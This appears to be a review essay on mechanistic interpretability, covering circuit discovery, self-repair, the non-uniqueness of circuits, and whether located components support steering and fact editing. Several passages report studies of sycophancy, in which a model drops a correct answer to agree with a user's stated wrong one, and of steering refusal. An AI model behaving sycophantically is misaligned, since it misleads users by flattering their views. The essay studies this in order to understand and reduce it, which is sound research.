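| JuntaLearner, one group of settings per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP, which estimates patching effects from gradients | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
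| MAttr, which learns which components to keep | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The first row overstates how well the method performs, because the researchers picked the settings for each task using the same scores they report. With one group of settings per model, JuntaLearner scores about the same as patching one head at a time, the procedure that self-repair is supposed to mislead. It did better on Llama. There it beat every rival on all three measures when the researchers pooled the tasks, and it took about 15 minutes on the slowest task instead of 97. MAttr does comparatively well on faithfulness and badly on net, which makes sense because it learns by patching everything outside the circuit.

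### What to hold fixed

The three groups of settings in the table's second row hold no witnesses. Holding every eligible witness lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 it raised net but lowered kill and faithfulness. Training on shrinking sets improved every score on every model compared with training on single heads. So the evidence that JuntaLearner finds better circuits mostly supports testing heads in sets, and the evidence for holding witnesses comes largely from the reversed ranking in GPT-2.

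Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't explain why holding every witness is harmful, but the likely reason is that it also holds the parts a component works through. The S-inhibition heads, for example, act through the name movers. If we hold the name movers at their usual outputs, patching the S-inhibition heads should barely change the answer, so they will seem to do almost nothing. Similarly, in the toy system, A appears irrelevant if we remove it while holding the gate's output at 1. We want to hold the parts that would compensate for A and leave free the parts that A works through, but we can't tell them apart without already knowing something about the mechanism.

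Other methods openly rely on such knowledge. Gong and colleagues look for backups by disabling a set of primary heads and seeing which other heads then become more important. When they disable the three name movers, the method ranks a documented backup above another head 94 per cent of the time. The figure falls to about 40 per cent, worse than guessing, when they disable other groups of three heads whose removal does similar damage, so the researcher has to know the primary heads first.

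Averaging over witness sets is meant to avoid this, and it partly does. Suppose we remove A from the toy system and hold B with probability p, leaving the gate free. A's average score is p, B's is 0 and C's is 1. A scores above B for any p greater than 0, even if we don't know that B is the spare. We only need to know which parts come after which, and in a transformer we can get that from the order of the layers.

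But the size of A's score is p, a number we chose. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a component's average score is positive exactly when it is an actual cause. So the choice of probabilities needn't affect whether a component counts as a cause, though it does affect how large a cause it appears to be.

Averaging can also hide a component's effect. Urbaniak and colleagues warn that witness sets that reveal nothing may outweigh the one that does. If a head had eight perfect substitutes, we would have to hold all eight fixed to see any effect, and a random half of the later heads would include all eight less than once in 250 draws. GPT-2's backups are imperfect, so holding even a few of them fixed should reveal part of what the name movers do.

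The calculation doesn't require a description of the mechanism, but checking its result does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could tell that 1.16 against 0.60 was a better answer than 0.14 against 0.74 because Wang and colleagues had already worked out which heads copy the name in the intact model and which take over when those are removed.

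## When several circuits fit the same behaviour

Trying every combination of removals on the toy system of a gate and two signal sources would still leave a researcher with two candidate mechanisms, one with an idle spare and one without. The removals therefore don't identify the mechanism in the statistical sense, which requires that the evidence and the stated assumptions together leave only one candidate.

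More data of the same kind may not help. If y = abx, measurements of x and y can show that ab is 6, but not whether a is 2 and b is 3 or the other way round. A researcher can assume that a is 2, but then her value for b is only as secure as that assumption. Or she can look for a different kind of evidence, such as a recording of what B does while A is still working.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

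Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of a network's behaviour can pass the usual tests for a mechanistic explanation. They used networks small enough to try every candidate circuit. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

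They define an explanation as a circuit together with a mapping. The mapping specifies which activations of each neuron count as 0 and which count as 1, so that we can read the neuron as a logic gate such as AND or OR. Two explanations are incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different gates or put the same gates in different places.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then, layer by layer, they listed every logic gate that fitted each neuron's activations. The circuits had 536 interpretations on average, or about 45,500 altogether.

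One neuron can pass as both an AND gate and an OR gate. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. If we count anything above 0.5 as a 1, the neuron is an OR gate. If we count only values above 1.5, it is an AND gate. The next layer may rule out one reading. But if two other neurons already compute OR and AND unambiguously, the output is "OR but not AND" however we read the first neuron, so both readings pass.

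Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match it under interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR on the same network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

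These counts probably exaggerate the problem. A circuit with one extra, useless connection presumably counts as a second circuit. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model has many things to compute. But differences in abstraction don't account for all the explanations. Sun and Toneva point out that every circuit has several interpretations if the level of abstraction can vary, since the circuit itself counts as one, but Méloux and colleagues still found thousands when they kept the level fixed at logic gates.

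### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2, using the Mary and John task among others. Their search gives each of the model's roughly 32,500 connections an adjustable number that controls whether to keep it. It then adjusts these numbers until the kept connections form a small circuit that gets the answer right on its own, while the rest of the model cannot. After finding one circuit, they repeat the search with a penalty for reusing its connections.

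This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that share only 96. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name higher in every test sentence. Without either one, the rest of the model did slightly worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 connections. When they ran the search 20 times, the circuits averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy and had just 11 connections in common.

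Those 11 connections alone give over 90 per cent accuracy, and three of them alone give 86.7 per cent. The three form a chain from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output. Cutting any one of these three in the full model still leaves accuracy above 99 per cent, so none of them is indispensable on its own.

Head 10.7 is a surprising part of this chain because it is a negative name mover, a head that lowers the logit of the name it attends to. The chain probably supplies the head's values but not its queries or keys, which determine where it attends. Without them, the head should attend to every position about equally. It would then lower the logit of "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. If so, the chain finds the answer by counting names. The full model relies on more than a count, since Wang and colleagues found that reversing the signal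 about the repeated name's position had a large effect, and position doesn't affect a count.

So a circuit that succeeds in isolation may do something the model doesn't normally do. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits, unlike backup heads, are already active in normal operation. The connections surely carry signals in the intact model, but setting everything else to zero shows only that they could produce the answer alone, not that the model relies on them for it.

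How many circuits fit also depends on how lenient the test is. A circuit passes if it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", even if it gives some other word a higher probability than either. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared a target based on the task alone with the stricter target of matching the full model's probabilities for every word. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 per cent under the task-only target and by 34 per cent under the stricter one. They suspect that the stricter target preserves connections unrelated to the task. That may be part of the explanation, but we should also expect fewer circuits to fit when the phenomenon is specified in more detail.

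A similar point applies to their claim that the model can do without the three-connection chain. When they prohibited all three connections, the search found no good circuit for the task as a whole. It succeeded only after they split the sentences by the order of the names. But if the right name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by copying the first name without detecting any repetition.

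Chen and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that rival circuits should be common in large models. Each connection adds something to the output, and there are so many possible sets of connections that some very different sets must add up to nearly the same total. If the right answer scores clearly higher than the others, the small difference between the totals doesn't change which answer the model gives.

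### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied Mamba-2, a non-transformer language model that carries forward a compressed state instead of looking back at earlier words. Gates control how strongly each token changes that state, and they respond unusually strongly to boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker at the start of a text.

In a version with 2.7 billion parameters, Jiang and Zhang used the gates to pick out the heads that specialise in the start marker, about 5 per cent of the total. They then took the 254 heads with the highest activation, which included only 13 of the specialists. Removing either set made the model's predictions worse. Near the start of a text, removing the specialists raised the loss (a measure of prediction error) by 1.70 more than removing random heads did, and removing the most active heads raised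 it by 2.40 more.

Perhaps the heads that the two sets share did all the damage. To check, Jiang and Zhang removed only the heads that belonged to one set and not the other:

| Model size | Tokens predicted | Extra loss, specialists only | Extra loss, most active only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | Near the start | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3 billion | Line breaks | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7 billion | Near the start | 0.82 | −0.16 |
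| 2.7 billion | Line breaks | 6.58 | 1.68 |

A negative number means removing the heads did less harm than removing random ones. Jiang and Zhang stress that every row has at least one group whose removal does harm, so the shared heads can't account for everything. But the last row is the only one where this is true of both groups.

Even that row doesn't show that there are two rival circuits. A clock needs both its spring and its catch, and both belong to one mechanism. If the model needs two separate sets of heads, the mechanism presumably includes both, and each way of choosing heads finds only part of it. GPT-2's circuits pose a different problem, because each can produce the answer without the other.

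The experiment also shows that the gates reveal little about what the heads do. Disturbing the gate signal used to find the specialist heads raised the loss by at most 0.16, while silencing those heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3.

Jiang and Zhang didn't find the same problem in the older Mamba-1 or in four transformers from the Pythia family. They suspect that it arises in Mamba-2 because many channels within a head share one gate. They advise selecting components in a second way and then removing those that appear in only one of the two sets, which requires only two more ablation runs.

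### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Makou and colleagues tested this directly, using their task of continuing a repeated sequence. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The prompts used tokens from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to more common, or a mixture of all four. They ran each of these five conditions three times in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

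Circuits for rarer and more common tokens looked different, but in the largest model most of the variation came from the search. Two circuits from different conditions shared on average 37 per cent of their combined connections, and two runs in the same condition shared only 38.5 per cent.

Connections that appeared in only one condition's circuit were also not specialised. When Makou and colleagues added them to the connections common to all conditions, the gain in accuracy on other conditions was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the condition they came from. In every model except the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. When the researchers swapped activations between prompts from different frequency bands, the answer followed the swapped-in activation at least 94 per cent of the time in the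 four larger models.

To check whether these tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and answering from the table depended on MLP blocks. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other in these six models, so the tests can tell two mechanisms apart, at least when they differ this much.

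Makou and colleagues distinguish several reasons why circuits might vary. The search may be unstable, several small circuits may be equally good, or the model itself may have independent pathways that do the same job. They have direct evidence for the first two but not the third. Only the third would be a discovery about how the model works rather than how we search it.

Their results are more compatible with those of Chen and colleagues than the titles suggest. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions recover only 14 per cent of the circuits' accuracy, so a strict intersection leaves out most of what the circuits need there too. And Chen and colleagues deliberately made their circuits differ from one another. Low overlap between circuits is good evidence that the search has no unique answer, but it doesn't show whether the circuits carry out different computations.

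### Membership, rank and role

One reason not to treat a circuit as the mechanism is that whether a component belongs to the mechanism would then depend on which circuit the search happens to return. A search for the smallest set of organs that can regulate the blood might return the left kidney one day and the right kidney the next, although the mechanism in a healthy person includes both. Several sufficient circuits may therefore each be an incomplete description of one redundant mechanism.

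Having several circuits is a bigger problem for rankings of components, because a component's rank can depend on the circuit in which it is measured. In the toy system where A and B both send the signal all the time, removing A from the circuit made up of A and the gate stops the output, so A ranks level with the gate. A doesn't appear in the circuit made up of B and the gate, and removing A alone from the whole system changes nothing. These measurements are all correct, but a ranking means little unless the researcher says which of them it reports. The scoring method matters too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that two popular methods produced circuits for the same task with an average overlap of only 0.23.

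*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how this affects the common claim that a particular group of neurons controls an answer. Yavuz asked three small language models questions that take two steps to answer, including one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". For each question he selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have on a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In most cases the model then preferred the answer to the simpler question, here "Simba".

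Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs another test. In those 17 cases, we can't say that any one neuron was necessary, even though the whole group had an effect.

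A description of what components do can hold across several circuits even when the components or their ranking differ. The circuits that Makou and colleagues found differ in many connections, but they share most of the previous token heads and induction heads. Whichever circuit we choose, we can say that these heads together find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

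The XOR network is less encouraging, since its thousands of explanations may share little beyond the claim that it computes XOR. We also cannot assume that one algorithm covers every example of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found using one variant of a task sometimes worked poorly on others, and warns that one faithful circuit can combine several mechanisms.

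### One decomposition or several

One response is that the tests are too weak, and that better ones would reveal the network's true parts. Williams and colleagues quote interpretability researchers who write of finding "ground truth network features" and of carving networks at their joints. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. This would exclude circuits that work only because everything else is missing, but nobody has shown that it would leave exactly one explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't an obvious solution either, since a candidate isn't false just because it has one more neuron.

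Williams and colleagues doubt that a model has one true decomposition. Biologists explain the same organism in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. They recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several explanatory models for different purposes. A researcher who wants to control a model's outputs may divide it up differently from one who wants to understand how it generalises. On this view, we should judge each decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

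This is convincing about levels. Nobody has to choose between a neuron's firing and the opening of its ion channels, because the second is part of how the first happens. But it doesn't solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues raised, since they fixed both the purpose and the level. If a neuron detects "either input" according to one explanation and "both inputs" according to another, the two can't both describe how the network uses that neuron. A pragmatist may accept either if both predict the output correctly, but she would have to choose if they predicted different results for an intervention she wanted to make.

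### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, leave open how many explanations there are and ask researchers to say what their causal claims assume. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification." A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit can reproduce a behaviour, but not that this circuit is the cause of it. To get from one to the other with activation patching, they argue, a researcher has to assume that:

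- the circuit includes every causal pathway for the behaviour;
- patching doesn't activate pathways that are normally dormant;
- the measured output, such as the logit difference, captures the behaviour in question.

They want authors to say whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it and list its assumptions. Authors should also test at least one assumption, or say what would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed.

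To show the need for this, Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them partially. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and another three did so partially. Two more coders examined 30 papers and also found no dedicated sections. By their count, between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a score for an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

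The larger audit is weak evidence. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract can't show whether the paper has a section on assumptions. They also often disagreed about what counts as partial disclosure. The smaller audit, by one coder, seems harsh on Wang and colleagues. The coder recorded no test that could have falsified their claim, but they did test whether their circuit was complete, and they reported sets of heads for which it clearly wasn't.

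The proposal doesn't depend on these counts, though. Lin and Liu expect the objection that such sections would become boilerplate, and they reply that reviewers should ask for assumptions that could be shown to be false. The three-connection chain in GPT-2 shows how this could work. Presenting it as the mechanism for choosing "Mary" requires assuming that head 10.7 does the same thing in the chain as in the full model. This assumption is probably false, and it is easy to check by comparing where the head attends in each case.

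## Whether circuit descriptions support intervention

According to Williams and colleagues, a key virtue of mechanistic explanations in general is that, by revealing the components and activities behind a phenomenon, they clarify how we might change or control it. They cite James Woodward and a 2013 book by Carl Craver and Lindley Darden. For example, someone who knows what a clock's pendulum does knows that she can lengthen it to make the clock run more slowly. She couldn't learn this from a list of the clock's parts ranked by how much damage their removal causes.

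Interpretability researchers often act on a shorter version of this idea: find the responsible components, then intervene on them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises more than 200 papers around it, and the CircuitKIT toolkit of Seth and colleagues implements it. CircuitKIT's modules for pruning, compressing and fine-tuning a model all take the same set of circuit scores as input, whichever discovery method produced them. The modules require a measure of each component's importance, but no description of what the component does.

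Whether scores are enough depends on the researcher's aim, which might be to disable a behaviour, alter it without disturbing anything else, edit one stored fact, or predict what the model will do with untested inputs.

### Disabling a behaviour

Disabling a behaviour is the least demanding aim. The researcher needs a set of components whose joint removal stops the behaviour, and she can find one without knowing what each component does. She needs to know the size of the joint effect but does not need to rank the components by individual contribution.

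The minimum number of components an intervention must target varies a lot. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes two tasks in which a model keeps track of a changing state. In one, cutting a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94 per cent of the effect under study. In the other, cutting any single component removed at most 24 per cent, and cutting a route of four connections removed 68.7 per cent. The model stored the state compactly in both tasks, so a compact representation doesn't guarantee that a single cut will remove most of the effect.

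Some measurements single out components that have little effect on the behavior being studied. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, found that removing the head whose attention shifted most when the model became sycophantic barely changed the output.

Even a correct score may apply only to the conditions of the test. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) reports that a few heads in Gemma-4-26B, a model that reads images and text, carry nearly all of the causal signal when it judges abstract relations. Zeroing the three strongest heads reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. But when the damaged model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it was right 100 per cent of the time. A team that had tested only direct answers would have wrongly concluded that the ability was gone. The team could not have learned otherwise from the scores, which measured only the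 heads' effect on direct answers, because the model used other components when it wrote out its reasoning.

### Circuits that many tasks share

Removing a circuit may also stop behaviours that the researcher wanted to keep. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani measured how often this happens on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the Mary and John task, a multiple-choice task about colours named in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of knowledge questions. They tested two versions of Gemma 2, two of Llama 3.2 and one of Qwen3, all with between 2 and 4 billion parameters.

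For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani scored every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10 per cent. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of its examples. They built circuits with each of two scoring methods, which estimate patching effects without patching every component in turn. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a component's activation between two inputs by the gradient, averaged over several points between those inputs. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to that component. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that passes credit back from the output one layer at a time, keeping the total credit constant. Li and Subramani then repeated the study with individual MLP neurons as the units.

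To find out whether a circuit is specific to its task, they compared two drops in accuracy on that task, one from removing its own circuit and the other from removing another task's circuit, averaged over the other five. If removing addition's circuit cost 60 points of accuracy on addition, and removing the others cost 55 on average, the specificity gap would be 5 points. These were the actual results:

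| Units | Scoring method | Median share of an example's circuit found in the task's circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Removing a task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks harms performance on that task barely more than removing another task's circuit does. These circuits still pass the usual tests, since they recur from one example to the next and, for most tasks, removing them does more harm than removing a random set of the same size and make-up. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but few of the neurons recur, so a circuit found on some examples gives little information about which neurons matter for the next one. For the Mary and John task, removing the neuron circuit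 didn't change accuracy at all. Using features instead of neurons in one Gemma model made little difference.

The gap is tiny for the Gemma models partly because their circuits almost inevitably overlap. Both models have the same architecture, with 234 heads and MLP blocks in total, and each example's circuit has room for 23 of them. EAP-IG fills more than 93 per cent of these circuits with MLP blocks, but each model has only 26 such blocks. Any two circuits will therefore almost inevitably share most of their blocks, and removing either one disables most of the model's MLP computation. It would be surprising if the model could still perform any task after that. The result is therefore stronger evidence that whole MLP blocks are too coarse a unit than that the tasks have no mechanisms of their own.

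The two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, also give different results. Their scores for the same components on the same example have an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task have an overlap of 0.23, which is less than the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks (0.56). If a researcher intervened on the top-ranked components, her choice of method would largely determine which components she changed.

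*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, October 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers also used EAP-IG, extracting circuits for ten tasks from five models, but they scored connections rather than components. They then tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task when every connection outside that circuit was patched with its value on an altered input. The circuit for calculating 2 * 1 + 3 resembled the circuit for the same sum written in words. It did not much resemble the circuit for spelling the expression out, although the input was the same. Arithmetic circuits mostly couldn't perform linguistic tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. The circuit for finding which part of a formula to calculate first and the circuit for parsing a sentence couldn't perform each other's tasks.

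Both results can be true. Suppose a kettle and a radio share a fuse. Pulling the fuse stops both, so a removal test shows that they depend on the same part. But the fuse and the radio won't boil water, so testing what each set of parts can do alone shows two separate systems. Li and Subramani ran removal tests, while Kisako and colleagues tested what each circuit could do without the rest of the model. Two tasks may also use the same MLP block through different connections, which would count as a difference when comparing connections. The two studies agree about addition. It was the only one of Li and Subramani's six tasks whose circuit had unique components that were clearly specific to the task. Removing them eliminated 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

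Someone who wants to disable arithmetic and leave language intact needs the removal test, because removal is the intervention she plans. Kisako and colleagues warn that low overlap doesn't establish independence, since a few shared connections may account for much of the performance.

### Telling apart heads with similar scores

A measure of side effects, such as the "net" score that penalises circuits for damage to other tasks, can reveal this kind of harm once someone has removed the circuit. Knowing what the components do can help researchers avoid it. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They studied science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly until the user names a wrong answer, as in "I believe the answer is (B)". The model then agrees with the user.

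Each head's output was patched from the run without the opinion into the run with it, to measure how far the right answer recovered. The heads with large effects fell into two groups, one a few layers before layer 17 and the other from layer 17 onwards. Ranking heads by effect alone would not have separated these groups.

To separate them, Chen and colleagues wrote a third prompt that contained no opinion but swapped the letters of the right answer and a wrong one. The model's letter also changes here, but it should, because the right answer has moved. The late heads had large effects in both comparisons, so they seem to retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. The early heads had large effects only when the user had stated an opinion. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, could recover the user's answer from the early heads' output but could not recover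 the correct answer.

Removing a small set of the early heads eliminated most of the sycophantic agreement and barely lowered accuracy on questions that didn't include an opinion. Removing the late heads would presumably also have reduced the agreement, but by damaging the model's ability to answer any question. Chen and colleagues decided which early heads to remove first by measuring the two outcomes they cared about, accuracy under pressure and ordinary accuracy. In two other models the opinion was spread over more heads, so removing heads gave a less clean result.

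### Whether locating components improves steering

Researchers often steer a model instead of removing components. They add a vector to some of its activations, or subtract one, while it runs. Several recent experiments show that it matters which activations they change. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), Gemma2-9B-it averaged 83.96 per cent accuracy on commonsense and maths questions when a localisation method chose which activations to steer, and 79.08 per cent when the choice was random. A much cruder method, choosing the activations that differed most between contrasting examples, gave 83.12 per cent, less than one point below the localisation method.

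*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) used a similar control with models that answer questions about images. Steering between 1 and 12 causally important heads, depending on the model, improved the models' answers about directions. Steering the same number of random heads mostly produced changes no larger than the noise. However, steering the important heads also had a larger side effect on the models' general question answering than steering random heads did.

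Other results on side effects are more encouraging. According to *Steering at the Source* (2026), steering a handful of heads that control style leaves the text more coherent than steering the residual stream, where all the components' outputs are mixed. *CircuitSteer* (2026) steers along a circuit of features and reports that a few dozen connections give the full effect, and adding more only makes the text less fluent. The method reduced sycophancy and toxicity without harming the models' knowledge or reasoning.

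Scores based on interventions seem to be better guides for steering than scores based on decoding. *COMPASS* (2026) found that steering the heads where a probe could best detect whether an answer was correct gave little or no improvement and sometimes did harm. Choosing heads by their effect on the next token's logits consistently raised accuracy in three models. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) steered a few heads to control refusal, sycophancy and style, and also got better results when they chose the heads with causal scores than with probes. In *ChainSearch* (2026), heads chosen because their activations separated two kinds of example did no better than random ones. Measuring the size of a head's causal effect is therefore useful for steering, but none of these methods required a description of what the chosen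 heads do.

The benefit also depends on the kind of intervention. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) studied audio-generating models. Confining one method of activation steering to the layers identified by patching improved the main measure of steering quality by about 40 per cent, but confining a weight-changing method to the same layers worsened it by more than 20 per cent.

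A positive result needs a control before we can credit it to localisation. Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, set out to improve models on mathematical word problems. They located the token at which a wrong solution departs from a right one. They then searched for heads and neurons that favour the right token when amplified, and fine-tuned only those. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy rose from 41.1 to 52.5 per cent after they updated just 1.59 per cent of its components. They also ran a version that used the same tokens but could update any component:

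| Model | Gain when updating only the chosen components | Gain when updating any component |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.4 points | 6.8 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.4 points | 12.1 points |
| OLMo-2-13B | 4.4 points | 4.2 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 5.5 points | 6.7 points |

The unrestricted version did slightly better on average, and side effects on general knowledge were small with both versions. A cruder way of finding the tokens gave smaller gains in every model, so the benefit came from locating the right moment in the solution. In this experiment, a tiny set of components was enough to produce the improvement, but choosing that set didn't make the models more accurate.

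### A well-located sign that won't change

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (November 2026) directly tested whether knowing where a model makes a decision lets us change it there. They used 4×4 determinant and integration-by-parts problems, and studied solutions in which the model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly.

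They replayed each solution up to the sign and measured, layer by layer, how far the sign the model wrote led the other sign. In all five models, this lead usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers. They identified a direction in the activations that corresponds to writing a minus, and subtracted it at the layers that contributed most. They also classified those layers as "stamps", which push towards a minus regardless of what the model is writing, or "amplifiers", which reinforce whichever sign is already ahead.

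| Model | Determinant errors that peak in the last quarter | Wrong minus signs flipped, determinants | Wrong minus signs flipped, integration | Type of main layer on determinant errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% | Stamp |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% | Stamp |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% | Amplifier |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% | Unclear |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 4% | Amplifier |

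Subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped 1 sign in 923, so the effect in the first four models is real. Phi has the most sharply located errors and hardly responds. Agarwal and colleagues registered this prediction before they scored the new cases.

They conclude that the type of mechanism predicts what steering can do, because stamps yield to subtraction and amplifiers resist it. Their results table doesn't support this. Llama's main layer is their purest amplifier, yet Llama has the highest flip rate on integration, while Qwen, their purest stamp, has the second lowest on both tasks. Two other facts about Phi explain its resistance better. About 15 of its layers write the sign, so the rest can compensate when a few are disturbed, and on determinants the wrong sign leads by a median of 17.8 logits. Removing the contributions of the top fifteen layers reduced that lead by only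 1.34. To predict whether an intervention will succeed, a researcher therefore needs to know how the layers that write the sign are organised and how large the lead is. The lead is a measure of the whole decision rather than a ranking of layers.

(Their measure of location is also very coarse. All five models score highly on it, which leaves little variation that could have predicted anything.)

The experiment also shows how knowing a direction's role helps predict the side effects of subtracting it. If the direction means "write a minus", subtracting it should spoil correct minus signs as well as repair wrong ones, and leave plus signs alone. In Llama, the subtraction broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs. Mistral was an exception, since the subtraction broke most correct signs of both kinds. None of the models had a direction for wrongness that a researcher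 could subtract to remove only the errors.

### Editing a stored fact

Researchers usually edit a model's weights to change a fact it has learned, for instance so that it outputs that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. One well-known method, ROME, edits a single layer. Its developers chose the layer with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that finds where restoring the original activations brings back the right answer. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer causal tracing identifies is largely unrelated to the layer where editing works best.

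A likely reason is that one procedure tests where a model retrieves a fact, while the other tests where an edit can change its answer. A model may retrieve a fact in one layer and pass it through later ones, so overwriting the information in a later layer can still make the model give the new answer.

Causal tracing doesn't always give a stable location either. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three phrasings of the prompt and got layers 16, 12 and 20. The results tended to fall in the same region of the model, but that isn't precise enough for a method that edits a single layer.

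Later work suggests that Hase and colleagues' finding holds for some models and not others. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers that mattered most for recalling facts were also the best ones to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because editing worked well over a much broader range of layers than causal tracing picked out. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so faulty measurement is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The practical way to find where editing worked was to test it at many layers.

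*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used records of people correcting AI agents to locate the computations behind the agents' mistakes. It then compared editing those computations with training the agents to imitate the corrections. One success was stable across repetitions, but no quick measurement predicted which approach would do better on a given model. In one case, the outcome differed between training runs of the same model that differed only in random seed.

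Editing a fact is also where sharing components between tasks does the most harm. An edit should change only that fact and what follows from it. Li and Subramani point out that changing a weight matrix may affect other behaviours if many tasks rely on it. A high score for an MLP block indicates that the block matters to the fact, but doesn't identify which of its weights hold only that fact.

### What each kind of evidence supports

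Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many of these disappointments arise because researchers draw conclusions of one kind from evidence of another. They use Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests.

A researcher may find that a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse. This association shows that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. If she changes the activations and the model refuses more often, she has interventional evidence that the change induces refusal under the conditions she tested. This does not show that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change will work against new attempts to trick the model. She may also ask the counterfactual question of what change would have made the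 model refuse a particular prompt that it answered. The answer holds only for that prompt, unless she also has a model of how the parts depend on one another.

The steering results fit this scheme well. Choosing attention heads with a probe uses an association to predict the effect of an intervention, and this often fails. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the best head in a Llama model predicted the right category 78.5 per cent of the time, but steering based on such heads produced no gain.

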